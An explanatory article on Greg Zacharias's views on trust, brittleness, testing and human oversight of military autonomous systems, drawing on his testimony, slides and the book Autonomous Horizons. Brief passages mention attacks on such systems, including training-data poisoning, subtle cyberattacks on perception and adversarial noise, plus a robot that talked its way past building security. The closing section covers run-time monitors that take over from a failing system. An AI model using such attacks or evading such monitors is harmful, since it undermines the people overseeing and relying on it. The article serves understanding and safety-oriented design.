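# Greg Zacharias on trust, brittleness and human judgment in autonomous military systems

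## Who is Greg Zacharias, and what does he mean by an autonomous system?

Greg L. Zacharias is an engineer of human-machine systems who, as Chief Scientist of the US Air Force from 2015 to 2018, advised its secretary and chief of staff on science and technology. The Air Force was then planning for aircraft, satellites and software that would do more of their work without step-by-step human control, and Zacharias explained the plans to Congress, industry and the press. His main work on the subject is *Autonomous Horizons: The Way Forward*, a book of about 400 pages published in 2019. It covers how such systems should behave, what would make them worthy of trust, and how the Air Force should build them.

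### From the shuttle autopilot to weapons testing

Zacharias came to autonomy from flight control. He was a second lieutenant at the Johnson Space Center in the 1970s, as Haux (2015) reported in *AF assigns new chief scientist*, and he wrote his master's thesis on a digital autopilot for the space shuttle, according to Intelsat's *Zacharias Pays Back Air Force as Chief Scientist*. He went on to the Draper Laboratory, then the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman, and then Charles River Analytics, a research company he cofounded and later ran, according to the biography in ITIF's *Greg Zacharias*. He also worked on studies of how the military models human behavior.

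Zacharias summarized his career at a congressional hearing, the transcript of which is the House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016). He said he had worked on people and machines for over 40 years, first on the shuttle autopilot, later on flight simulation, and most recently on software that helps people make better decisions. The common theme is the pairing of a person with a control system, which is also the subject of nearly everything he later said about autonomy. He did not list weapons as such.

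AIAA's *Greg Zacharias* lists him as Chief Scientist for the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 2018 to 2021. That office approves the plans for operational and live-fire tests of new weapons and reports to Congress on how the weapons perform. He thus moved from an office that promoted autonomous systems to one that had to judge whether they worked. A successor took over in December 2021, according to SOF Week's *Mr. Jeremy S. Werner, PhD, ST*. Zacharias has since joined Pasteur Labs, and he leads the aerospace research and development domain at AIAA, the American society of aerospace engineers.

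He continued to speak about autonomy after the book. The slides for a July 2021 talk, Zacharias (2021), *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, cover the testing of autonomous systems. He reported that his office had begun to receive test plans that included "partial autonomy" in single components, and that it was working on interim guidelines for them. He recommended that testers treat the person and the machine together as the system under test.

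### Whose views the record carries

The record of Zacharias's views is small, and little of it is his alone. In November 2015 he testified before a House subcommittee alongside officials from the Navy and the Army. The subcommittee had asked how the Air Force was carrying out the 2012 recommendations on autonomy from the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. His written statement, Zacharias (2015), *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, is therefore mostly a report on Air Force Research Laboratory programs. His few spoken answers are a better guide to his own thinking.

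Much of the conceptual groundwork comes from Mica Endsley, Zacharias's predecessor as Chief Scientist and a specialist in situation awareness (perceiving what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next). Endsley wrote the first volume of the series, the U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), and announced two more. In his written statement, Zacharias credited her and undertook to produce the other two. His 2016 slides, also titled *Autonomous Horizons*, restate her volume at length, covering how automation has failed its operators, how control should pass back and forth between person and machine, and what each must know about the other. On other slides he credits the Defense Science Board, Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work and a study of airline accidents. The slides are therefore good evidence that Zacharias endorsed the ideas in them, but poor evidence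 that he originated them.

Zacharias's name stands alone on the title page of *Autonomous Horizons* (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), but the report form at the front also lists Steven Rogers and Mike Mendenhall of the Air Force Research Laboratory and Bert Peterson of the Air Force Institute of Technology. The acknowledgments thank another 29 people for contributing to discussions and written sections, and Zacharias calls the work "very much a team effort". A disclaimer states that the opinions are the author's and do not necessarily represent those of the Air Force or the Department of Defense. Endsley's volume has a similar one, so neither book is official policy. The 2019 book is best read as the position of a group that Zacharias led and answered for.

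The series ran late. At a talk in 2016, Zacharias said he expected the second volume that summer and the third in 2017, according to *Building Skynet* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. The second appeared in March 2019, after he had left the post. A slide in the 2021 talk is headed "Towards a Three-Volume Set", which suggests that the third was still unfinished six years after Endsley had announced it. It is unclear whether it came out later. Most of the 2021 talk is about testing autonomous systems, which was part of the third volume's intended subject.

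### Four expectations in place of a definition

Zacharias and colleagues prefer the workplace sense of autonomy to the ordinary sense of self-government, which fits a military machine badly. An employee with a good deal of autonomy can decide how to do the job but still has assignments, deadlines and standards to meet.

They also want to distinguish autonomy from automation. A system that lands an airliner hands-off completes a well-defined task that a pilot used to do. In their view, it is a mistake to call such systems autonomous once they become complicated. Endsley had drawn the line less sharply, describing autonomy as "well-designed and highly capable automation" at one end of a spectrum of control. Her own examples show the problem with that approach. The U.S. Air Force volume lists automatic recovery from an impending crash into terrain as a kind of automation, but some pages later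 it gives the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which does this, as an example of full autonomy.

Engineers had long tried to settle such cases with a scale of levels from manual control to full autonomy. The levels proved hard to use in design, partly because people adapt to automation in ways that designers do not expect. In 2012 the Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to drop the levels and instead ask which cognitive functions the person should handle and which the computer should, allowing the answer to change from one phase of a mission to the next. Under the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2013 definition, an autonomous system had to respond to situations that its designers had neither programmed nor anticipated. The Defense Science Board's 2016 definition required it to develop courses of action and choose among them based on its knowledge of the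 world and itself.

Zacharias and colleagues thought these definitions were heading in the right direction, but that no definition would be detailed enough to build from. They therefore adopted what they call a "placeholder" instead of a formal definition. It is a four-part list of what a person should be able to tell an autonomous system and what the person should not have to tell it.

- WHAT to do: the goals of the task and its place in the overall mission.
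- WHAT NOT to do: operating constraints or rules of engagement.
- Perhaps some of the WHY: the supervisor's objectives or the commander's intent.
- But not HOW: neither the methods nor the response to conditions that nobody planned for, such as a system failure or an adversary's move.

A footnote adds that the traffic should run both ways, with the machine passing relevant information back to people.

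In an invented example, a relief convoy must cross a river before dark, and an officer sends an unmanned aircraft ahead to look at the bridge. The WHAT is to find out by five o'clock whether the bridge can carry trucks. The WHAT NOT is flying close to the border to the north or below 300 meters over the town. The WHY is that the convoy must choose between the bridge and a ford ten kilometers downstream. The officer does not specify a route, a sensor or the number of passes. Low cloud then settles over the bridge. An aircraft that can only follow programmed waypoints flies its route and returns with pictures of cloud. An autonomous system in Zacharias's sense could try radar or wait for a gap. Because the WHY includes the ford as an alternative, the system could also inspect the ford instead and report that the bridge remains in doubt.

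Some well-known drones don't meet this standard. Zacharias told AFCEA, the armed forces' communications and electronics association, that the Predator "really isn't autonomous" because it senses so little of its surroundings or even of its own engine.

The working definition describes a relation between a supervisor and a machine without specifying how the machine works, so a rule-based planner and a neural network could both qualify. That suits a book intended to bring several research communities under one framework, but the boundary is vague. A household thermostat also receives a goal without instructions on how to reach it. The requirement to cope with unplanned conditions excludes the thermostat, but the definition doesn't specify how many such conditions a machine must handle, or how well. The definition is also broader than the test in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, because it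 can include machines that have nothing to do with weapons, while the directive's test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

### Proficiency, trust and flexibility

Because the boundary is soft, the authors focus less on whether a machine is autonomous than on how it should behave. They set requirements under three headings, which designers can break down further.

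Proficiency is how well a system does its task in the environment and with the teammates it will have in operation. The book links it to four properties. A proficient system senses its surroundings, reasons about them and acts on them in a closed loop ("situated agency"). It has more than one way of reasoning about a problem, from simple rules to planning ("adaptive cognition"). It works with other machines, in ways that can produce group behavior that no one designed ("multiagent emergence"). It also learns from experience. Trust has separate requirements, including that people can follow the system's reasoning and have trained with it.

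Flexibility depends on both, and comes in three forms. Flexibility of task means that a system can change its job as the mission requires; one of the book's examples is an aircraft that switches from reconnaissance to jamming. Flexibility of role, called peer flexibility in the book, means that a system can act as a subordinate, an equal or a supervisor. The book's example is Auto GCAS, which is subordinate to the pilot until it detects a likely collision with the ground. If the pilot does not respond to its warnings, it takes control, puts the aircraft on a safe path, and becomes subordinate again once the pilot takes over. Flexibility of method, or cognitive flexibility, means that a system can solve a problem in more than one way. The examples are IBM's Watson, which drew on hundreds of question-answering programs to win at *Jeopardy!*, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined tree search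 with neural networks.

A system must be proficient to be flexible, because it has no basis for changing its task if it cannot assess its situation. It also needs people's trust, because they allow it a wider range of tasks, roles and methods as they come to trust it. Zacharias and his colleagues acknowledge that the idea has precursors. They sorted five problems with automation that Endsley had listed into one that concerns the machine's proficiency and four that concern its interaction with people. Their forms of flexibility generalize the "dimensions of autonomy" of the defense analyst Paul Scharre.

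These are design requirements, not experimental results, and the examples meet them only in part. Auto GCAS changes its role but has a single task. Watson and AlphaGo had several methods, but each played a game with fixed rules. The scheme is also in some tension with the working definition, because it expects a good machine to be able to change its own goal, while the definition has people tell the machine WHAT to do. Both can hold if the commander's intent and the list of prohibitions stay fixed while the immediate task changes, as in the case of the bridge and the ford, but then much depends on how completely people have stated the intent and the prohibitions.

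### Motion, rest and the loop

Zacharias wanted to distinguish autonomy from robots. At the 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, he used two phrases he credited to Craig Fields, a former director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. He used "autonomy in motion" for the familiar kind, such as remotely piloted aircraft, self-driving cars and underwater vehicles, which have sensors, some onboard intelligence, and motors or control surfaces. He used "autonomy at rest" for systems whose intelligence is in a command or planning center instead of a vehicle. These systems still take in data and reason about them, but their output is a recommendation, a spoken answer or a display.

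In the book, most of the hoped-for benefits to the Air Force as an organization come from autonomy at rest, in cyber defense, air operations centers and intelligence analysis. In a 2016 interview quoted by Intelsat, Zacharias gave the example of drone video, which analysts watched by eye but machine vision could monitor instead. When someone at his talk that year asked about gun-wielding robots, he replied that they were far off but "always a concern". He expected most of the benefits of autonomy to come from "non-killer applications" such as decision aids, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

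Other recurring terms describe the person's role. With a person in the loop, the machine needs approval for each action. With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. "Out of the loop" has two meanings. It can describe a design in which nobody approves or supervises the individual action. In Endsley's volume, it describes an operator who is nominally on the loop but has lost track of events, notices a fault late and then takes too long to diagnose it. The U.S. Air Force volume traces this to displays that give too little feedback, to the difficulty of staying vigilant (attention can slip after as little as 30 minutes), and to the shift from doing a task to watching it.

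Zacharias did not use "in the loop" and "on the loop" strictly. In written answers after the 2015 hearing, he said that the Air Force was moving from "man in-the-loop" to "man on-the-loop" in cyber defense, where a correct response can come too late if it takes more than milliseconds. A 2016 slide says "Keep humans in the loop", but it describes a person who oversees the system and can modify its behavior as needed, which is supervision on the loop. By 2019, Zacharias and colleagues favored taking the cyber operator out of the loop, arguing that defenses must respond in less than a millisecond. No person can approve or veto a response at that speed, so any human control has to come from the goals and prohibitions that people give the system before an attack begins.

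## When does he think people should trust a machine?

People who set a machine's goals and limits in advance still have to decide how far to rely on it. Zacharias thought their trust should match what the machine can do. In his 2015 written statement, he called for "appropriate" levels of trust between people and machines, and added in a footnote that "appropriate" was the key qualifier. He wrote that overtrusting a poor system can lead to misuse and mishaps, while undertrusting a competent one can lead to disuse and inefficiency. His aim is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand.

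Zacharias and colleagues borrow their definition of trust from management research. To trust another party is to make oneself vulnerable to its actions, expecting it to do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. They argue that trust matters more to the military than to most businesses because the consequences of failure are worse. An autonomous forklift may drop a pallet, but a wrong decision in combat can kill people, so a level of reliability that is good enough for a warehouse may be too low for a weapon.

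### The trust-reliability diagram

Zacharias's 2016 slides and the later book share a simple diagram, with a system's reliability on the horizontal axis and a person's trust in it on the vertical axis. It is based on a 2003 review of trust in air traffic systems that Christopher Kelly and colleagues wrote for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. Splitting each axis into low and high gives four quadrants:

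- High reliability and high trust: the trust is appropriate, and the person gets the benefit of the system.
- Low reliability and low trust: the distrust is appropriate, and the person relies on something else.
- Low reliability and high trust: this is overtrust, which can end in catastrophe.
- High reliability and low trust: this is undertrust, which leaves a good system unused.

Zacharias cites a case of overtrust in which a DC-10 landed at Kennedy Airport in New York about 50 knots too fast and about halfway along the runway. The probable cause was a faulty automatic throttle. The crew, who apparently were not watching the airspeed, never noticed. Relying on the throttle may have been reasonable on most flights, but it became overtrust once the throttle failed.

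The user is not always solely to blame. Zacharias and colleagues also discuss a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when the car's Autopilot failed to identify a truck across its path. US accident investigators cited the driver's inattention but also faulted a design that let him disengage from driving for long periods.

Undertrust can also cause deaths, although the 2015 footnote mentions only disuse and inefficiency. In 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Germany. Their onboard collision-avoidance systems had instructed the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb, but an air traffic controller, unaware of this, told the Tupolev to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller. Zacharias lists the accident under conflicting intentions within a team, but it also fits the undertrust quadrant, because the Tupolev's crew overrode a system that was right. *Distrust of Automation*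 (2021), slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, mentions reluctance to use automation as a possible factor in a Black Hawk helicopter crash that killed seven US Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen.

Zacharias presents the diagram as a simple model and notes that trust depends on many other things. The diagram also gives each system a single position, although a system that works well in clear weather and badly in fog needs two.

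### When a second opinion helps

Another of the 2016 slides shows that the value of a machine's advice depends on how the person uses it. Suppose that a person answers a question correctly 90% of the time and a machine 85% of the time. If both examine the data independently, and one correct answer is enough, the pair fails only when both are wrong:

1 − (1 − 0.90) × (1 − 0.85) = 0.985, or 98.5%

If they work in a chain, with the person seeing only what the machine passes on, both must be right:

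0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765, or 76.5%

When a machine screens material before an analyst sees it, the two together do worse than either would alone. If the machine misses a vehicle in drone video, for example, the analyst never sees it.

The 98.5% is a ceiling that assumes the person and the machine make their mistakes independently. If the machine made a mistake whenever the person did, the pair could do no better than 90%. The figure also assumes that the person always recognizes the right answer when the two disagree. Both are right in 76.5% of cases. In another 22%, only one is right (the person in 13.5%, the machine in 8.5%), and the result depends on how the person settles the disagreement.

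| What the person does when only one is right | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| Always recognizes the right answer | 98.5% |
| Always keeps their own answer | 90% |
| Tosses a coin | 87.5% |
| Always defers to the machine | 85% |

A person who always defers to this machine therefore does worse than one working alone. To benefit from its advice, the person must settle more than about 61% of these disagreements correctly, which takes some knowledge of when the machine is more likely to be right.

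### Six barriers and four tenets

Some of what makes people trust a machine also makes them trust each other. Drawing on a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, Zacharias and colleagues list competence, dependability, integrity, predictability, timeliness and the reduction of uncertainty. They then add six barriers to trust in machines:

- The machine solves problems in ways unlike a person's, so people suspect that its method is faulty.
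- It cannot explain its assumptions, data or reasoning.
- It does not monitor its own health or its surroundings, and so may be overconfident.
- It and its human partner lack a shared understanding of their goals, limits and roles.
- It lacks the speech, tone and facial expressions that people use with each other.
- It and its human partner have not trained together, so the person does not know where to trust it.

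The paper credits several of these barriers to the Defense Science Board's 2016 report, but Zacharias's slides had listed all but the lack of joint training before the report was released. Some of the barriers are also good reasons for distrust. A machine that cannot tell when it is damaged deserves less trust, and the remedy is to fix the machine, since reassuring its users would only produce overtrust.

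In response, the book sets out four "tenets of trust", which it wants designers to apply from the start.

"Cognitive congruence and transparency" recommends designing a system to approach a problem as a skilled person would. This depends on a shared context, or frame. A traffic jam means being late for work if the driver is on the morning commute, but late for dinner if the driver is going to a restaurant, and a machine with the wrong frame would misread it. Where the machine must reason differently, the designer should at least let people trace how it reached its answer. This can reduce performance, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun questioned whether it was needed, asking how interpretable a taxi driver is. The authors reply in a footnote that interpretability matters once the driver takes you to the wrong airport. At the 2015 hearing, Zacharias said that an adequate system that can explain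 itself may be better than an optimal one.

Under the situation awareness tenet, a machine should keep track of its surroundings, its mission, its own condition and, ideally, its human partner. The person needs a matching picture of the machine. The authors consider a perfect match "exceedingly unlikely", so the designer has to decide how much overlap the task requires. If each partner models the other, each model should also include the other's model of oneself, and so on without end, but the authors expect practical systems to stop at one level. They also want the machine to estimate its confidence in its own decisions, especially when conditions may take it outside its operating envelope.

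Human-systems integration concerns displays and controls. A clumsy interface can undermine even well-calibrated trust, because a person who rightly doubts a recommendation may let it pass if correcting it takes too much work. More information can also make things worse, since a display of the machine's calculations may hide the facts that matter. The paper's example of a good design is an Air Force Research Laboratory system for directing several unmanned vehicles. The operator can call a "play" by giving only its type and location, such as air surveillance of a particular building. The system recommends a vehicle, finds the shortest route and warns if the vehicle will be late. The operator can add details the system lacks, such as the current visibility, or take manual control. Operators can thus vary how much they rely on the system according to the task and their trust in it.

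Under the tenet on teaming and training, people and machines should practice together, both when the machine is working properly and when it is not. The authors cite a 2017 review of 51 studies of human teams, which found that classroom lessons in teamwork did not improve performance, while workshops, simulations and reviews of real missions did. They concluded that only simulation would work for teams that included machines, because machines could not yet hold the conversations that workshops and reviews require. Large language models have since weakened that restriction. The authors also recommend testing such teams with stale data and tasks beyond the machine's competence, to see how the person copes.

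### How F-16 pilots came to trust Auto GCAS

Zacharias's main example of trust in a working military system was Auto GCAS, which takes over when a pilot, perhaps disoriented or blacked out, is about to hit the ground. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and compares its projected path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Pilots at first put up "fierce resistance" to the system, according to ASASI.

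Pilots could switch the system off, so it had to avoid annoying them. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the developers set its timing. Pilots flew toward terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated their anxiety. The developers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment a hard pull-up could clear the ground.

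Zacharias cited this paper to Congress as a source on a two-year study of trust in Auto GCAS, but its new data come from engineers. Fifteen answered a survey and 12 gave interviews. When asked how much automation they would accept in the system, 80% of the engineers chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then reports what it did to the person. In a separate part of the project, 65% of the test pilots chose the same level.

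*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability, a recovery maneuver that matched their own training, and two chevrons on the display that move together as a recovery approaches. But test pilots knew the system unusually well, so their trust is a poor guide to how much pilots in ordinary squadrons would trust it.

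A four-year follow-up with operational pilots was under way when Zacharias testified. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) gives three years of results for F-16 pilots.

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Trust in Auto GCAS | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Highly variable, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high and universal | About 34% |

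The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery. In the first year, many pilots knew little about the system, early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it turned off. The tipping point was a video of a recovery that saved a student pilot. Pilots also grew familiar with the maneuver by triggering it in training. Engineers used the study's findings to improve the system.

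Auto GCAS had saved two pilots by the time of Zacharias's testimony in November 2015. By May 2020 it had saved 10 pilots and nine F-16s, according to its codeveloper, Lockheed Martin, in Defence Blog.

The study shows that pilots can come to trust a machine that takes control from them. It is weaker evidence that their trust was calibrated, because it measured how much they trusted the system but not whether they knew when it might fail. It also can't separate the effects of better software, more training and stories of rescues, which all came at about the same time. High trust was probably justified, because Auto GCAS has one narrow task and its engineers designed it to prevent up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. Still, a memorable video can raise trust more than a single success justifies. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots who expected the system to always save them might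 fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them take greater risks near the ground.

### Machines that seem to understand

Zacharias saw a particular risk of overtrust in machines that look or talk like people. In the 2016 slides he warned that lifelike avatars, gestures or a "glib conversational interface" could lead users to credit a machine with abilities it lacks. His example was ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by using simple pattern matching to turn the user's statements into replies. It fooled many of the people who talked to it. The book also describes a 2017 experiment in which a robot got past building security by posing as a food-delivery robot.

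The warning that human-like features can cause overtrust is in tension with the tenets, because Zacharias and colleagues also treat the lack of natural speech and expression as a barrier to trust. They are inconsistent about why overtrust happens. In one passage they say that human-like robots may hinder transparency, and in another that a system seems too human because it has "too much transparency". The first explanation makes more sense, since a fluent sentence reveals little about how the machine produced it.

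ELIZA and the robot show that people can misjudge a machine because of its manner, but neither case measures how often people follow bad advice, least of all in a military setting. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that few US military research programs on autonomy or AI directly studied trust in human-machine teams, and that much of the wider research concerned older kinds of automation. Researchers could test Zacharias's warning directly by giving officers the same advice in fluent and plain form, some of it wrong, and counting how often they accepted the errors. Without such evidence, the warning is plausible but the size of the effect is unknown.

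### Reliability or fit

Anthony Pfaff of the US Army War College thinks the military puts too much weight on reliability when deciding whether to trust AI. In *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), he accepts that standard for a model that identifies enemy vehicles, because people can check the answers. It works less well for language models that predict an enemy's intentions or draft a battle plan. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a spurious correlation. Pfaff would ask whether the people and machines together fit their environment, meaning that they notice what matters, form plausible explanations and revise them as events unfold.

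Pfaff also reports an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can often be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention and lose their skills. Average accuracy does not support this. A person who is right 90% of the time alone will be right 99% of the time if they always defer to a machine that is right 99% of the time. The argument is stronger when the remaining 1% includes disasters that an attentive person would have caught.

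Zacharias could reply that his approach already includes much of what Pfaff means by fit. His group defined proficiency by how a system performs in its environment and with its teammates, and he later urged testers to evaluate the person and the machine together. The tenets also include shared goals and traceable reasoning. Even when a system fits well, a commander must decide whether to act on a particular forecast, and can be too ready or too reluctant to do so.

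Pfaff's objection is a more serious problem for the trust-reliability diagram. To place a system on the horizontal axis, someone has to know how reliable it is, and a one-off judgment about an enemy's intentions may have no track record. Analysts could score the system on many smaller predictions, such as whether a unit will move within two days, but a good score would not guarantee a sound campaign plan. A commander would then have to base trust on weaker evidence, such as how recent the data are and whether the reasoning holds up under questioning.

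## Why does he think machines fail outside the conditions they were designed for?

A system's track record covers only the conditions in which people have used it. Engineers design and test a machine for a certain range of conditions, called its operating envelope. A machine that works well inside that range may fail sharply outside it, a tendency known as brittleness. Zacharias thought designers would always miss some situations, however many they tried to foresee, so he wanted machines that could cope with unforeseen ones.

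### Four shortcomings and their remedies

Zacharias and colleagues list four shortcomings of automatic and autonomous systems. Their remedies are the four properties of a proficient system.

| Shortcoming | Remedy | How the remedy should help |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sensing of the environment and poor feedback from it | Situated agency | The system sees what its actions have done and corrects them |
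| A single, often brittle line of reasoning | Adaptive cognition | The system changes its method when one fails |
| Reliance on one agent that does everything | Multiagent emergence | A group of simpler machines carries on when some of them fail |
| No learning from experience | Experiential learning | The system improves with use and can pass on what it has learned |

In this list the authors use the word "brittle" only for the second shortcoming, but the others also leave a machine unprepared for change. A basic thermostat measures only temperature, so it heats an empty house. A newer one that detects people can avoid this. Designers often prefer a single agent because they expect it to be easier to build and more predictable, but then one failure can end the mission. Robots that follow four simple rules (head for a destination, keep apart, stay with the group, avoid obstacles) can instead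 move as a flock, which keeps going when some of them break down. Most automation is also hand-coded and does not learn during its lifetime. The authors cite Tesla's fleet as an exception, because what one car learns reaches all the others.

People now make up for much of what designers fail to foresee. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. When crews needed to hit moving vehicles, they worked out how to do it with the same bomb. An autonomous weapon would have no crew to adapt it to uses its designers hadn't planned for.

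Brittleness is a bigger problem in war than in commercial use because an enemy can exploit it. Suppose a vision system fails in one in 10,000 combinations of light, angle and background. A warehouse robot that meets these combinations at random will rarely fail. An enemy who discovers one that causes failure can recreate it every time, so a failure rate measured in peacetime may be a poor guide to war. In his 2021 slides, Zacharias listed several ways to attack an autonomous system, including "poisoning" its training data and tuning a cyberattack to have subtle effects on its perception.

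### When one method fails

The book illustrates adaptive cognition with a 2018 Boston Dynamics video. A doglike robot without an arm walks up to a closed door, and a second robot with an arm opens it. The authors were almost certain that people were controlling the robots off camera, but they consider how the robots might have done it alone.

One traditional method uses if-then rules. The first robot's goal is to leave through the door. The door is closed, so it adopts the smaller goal of opening it. It has no rule for opening doors, so it calls the second robot. Suppose the second robot's battery then dies in front of the door. If no rule covers a dead battery, the first robot is stuck, even if the room has another door wide open. A programmer could add one, but the next surprise would require another. A robot that could restate its goal as leaving the room by any route would look for the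 other door.

A machine can also apply several methods to one problem, as Watson did. A separate program, trained on questions with known answers, chose among the answers those methods produced. It also estimated how likely the chosen answer was to be right, which helped determine whether Watson answered.

A military aircraft could similarly navigate by satellite signals, by comparing the ground with a stored map, and by tracking its own accelerations. If an enemy jams the satellite signals, the other two methods still work. This protection depends on the methods failing under different conditions. Appendix I of the book, on testing, explains why copies of the same program do not help. If two copies of a mechanical part each fail once in 1,000 flights, independently of each other, both will fail together about once in a million flights. If a program fails once in 1,000 flights because of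 a logical error, a second copy contains the same error and fails on the same flights.

The part that chooses among the methods can also be brittle. If it has learned only from flights in clear weather, it may keep relying on the camera in fog.

### What deep learning changed

Zacharias and his colleagues divide the history of AI into three "waves", following John Launchbury of DARPA. In the first, engineers wrote down experts' knowledge as rules, as in the tax program TurboTax. In the second, which was under way in 2019, programs learned statistical patterns from large amounts of data, which seemed to avoid the need to write endless rules. Zacharias and his colleagues expected a third wave of machines that could explain their reasoning, learn from few examples and handle tasks they had not been programmed for.

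Deep learning belongs to the second wave. It adjusts the connections in a many-layered neural network until the network makes few errors on its training examples. The authors credit it with recent advances in speech, vision and translation, but say second-wave systems are impressive on average and often unreliable in individual cases. They blame the training objective, because a network can minimize its average error without learning the task as a person understands it. If one training picture in 1,000 shows a vehicle in snow, a network can get every snow picture wrong and still score 99.9%. Carefully chosen noise can also make a network mislabel a picture that a person can still easily recognize.

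Deep learning therefore replaced one kind of brittleness with another. A rule-based program may stop when no rule applies, like the robot at the door. A neural network will usually give an answer anyway, and that answer may look no different from a good one.

This makes it more important for a machine to detect when it has left its operating envelope. In his 2016 slides, Zacharias lists awareness of that envelope as one of the functions of an autonomous system. This awareness is fairly easy to build when a sensor can measure the relevant condition. For example, an aircraft tested in winds of up to 40 knots can compare the current wind speed with that figure. Software can only estimate how far a street scene differs from a million training pictures, because no instrument measures it. The boundaries also depend on the situation and may move over time, according to a slide Zacharias took from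 the Defense Science Board.

### Why nobody can test everything

Engineers might hope to find the edge of the envelope by testing. In his 2015 written statement to Congress, Zacharias gave four reasons why they cannot test such systems exhaustively:

- The software is complex and can show "emergent" behavior that nobody anticipated, so testers cannot try it under all foreseeable conditions.
- The system interacts with its surroundings, and the possible combinations of inputs, outputs and conditions are too numerous to specify.
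- The system works with people, who must take part in some of the tests in real time, and this limits how many tests there can be.
- A system that learns will change its behavior, so testers may have to test and certify it again.

The Air Force had known about the problem for years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Werner Dahm, an earlier Chief Scientist, said the Air Force had no way to verify highly adaptable autonomous systems, and that this would be his top priority for extra research money.

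A small calculation shows the scale. The Department of Defense guidebook names ten weather factors that can affect an autonomous system, such as cloud, wind and sun angle, and eight terrain factors, such as vegetation and snow. If each has only three settings (say low, medium and high), the number of combinations is:

3¹⁸ = 387,420,489

Running every combination would take about 12 years in a simulator at one per second, and more than 44,000 years in live tests of one hour each. The guidebook also lists seven kinds of background clutter, including pedestrians, wildlife and radio traffic. Adding these at three settings each raises the total number of combinations to about 847 billion, not counting anything the enemy might do.

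Testers can learn a lot without trying every combination, because a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings among the first 18 factors. Those tests would include fog with snow, but might miss a failure that requires fog, snow, a low sun and a parked truck together. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million trials, testers need about three million trials in a row without a failure, and the result applies only to the mix of conditions they used.

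Zacharias's statement described several responses that the Pentagon and the Air Force Research Laboratory were pursuing. Testing would continue throughout a system's life. Researchers were also studying whether to license machines somewhat as the military licenses pilots. They were developing checks that run during operation, meant for systems whose learning had left earlier verification incomplete.

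Appendix I adds mathematical methods. Engineers might prove, for example, that a neural network's output will always stay within certain limits, even if they cannot analyze everything the network does. The appendix also recommends "assurance cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Testers would extend these arguments as they discovered surprises, some of which might have no identifiable root cause.

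The Department of Defense now recommends something close to licensing, which it calls task-based certification. A system can earn approval for specific tasks in limited operations, then gain more approvals as it matures. This is sensible, but the comparison with pilots is imperfect because a neural network's skills may not carry over to new conditions the way people's tend to. An examiner who watches a pilot land in one crosswind can reasonably infer that the pilot will manage a slightly different one. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, argues in an April 2026 policy paper that a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. If so, approval based on tests in Texas would be little evidence that the model works in Europe. The think tank CNAS (2025) also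 cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not match its performance in operations.

### Do run-time checks resolve the tension?

Zacharias lists learning and emergent behavior among his remedies for brittleness, but also among his reasons why testing is hard. In his 2021 slides, he states that both make it hard for an evaluator or a human teammate to follow what a system is doing.

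Emergent behavior is hard to predict almost by definition. Zacharias and colleagues cite a test that counts behavior as emergent only if it surprises an observer who knows the design. They also report that designers usually find the rules for a group of machines by trial and error in simulation. A flock that finds an unplanned way around an obstacle may also do something unplanned and harmful. They quote a warning from the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment that unintended interactions involving intelligent machines are among the largest risks of AI.

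Learning can make a system brittle. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a hypothetical vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could keep it off drivable ground. A system that keeps learning from everyday conditions may also forget how to handle rare but important ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Because the range of conditions it can handle may shrink as it learns, a test result only shows how the system performed at the time.

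Run-time checks are a partial remedy. A separate program monitors the system and, if it detects danger, takes over and puts the system into a safe state. Auto GCAS does this for human pilots. If the monitor is simple and does not learn, engineers can verify it once, however much the main program changes.

In 2021 Zacharias pointed out that monitors need testing too, and joked that it was "homunculi all the way up", as if each monitor were a little man who needed another to watch him. This is too pessimistic for some dangers. The chain can stop at a monitor like Auto GCAS, which can detect that an aircraft is about to hit the ground without information about how the program flying it works.

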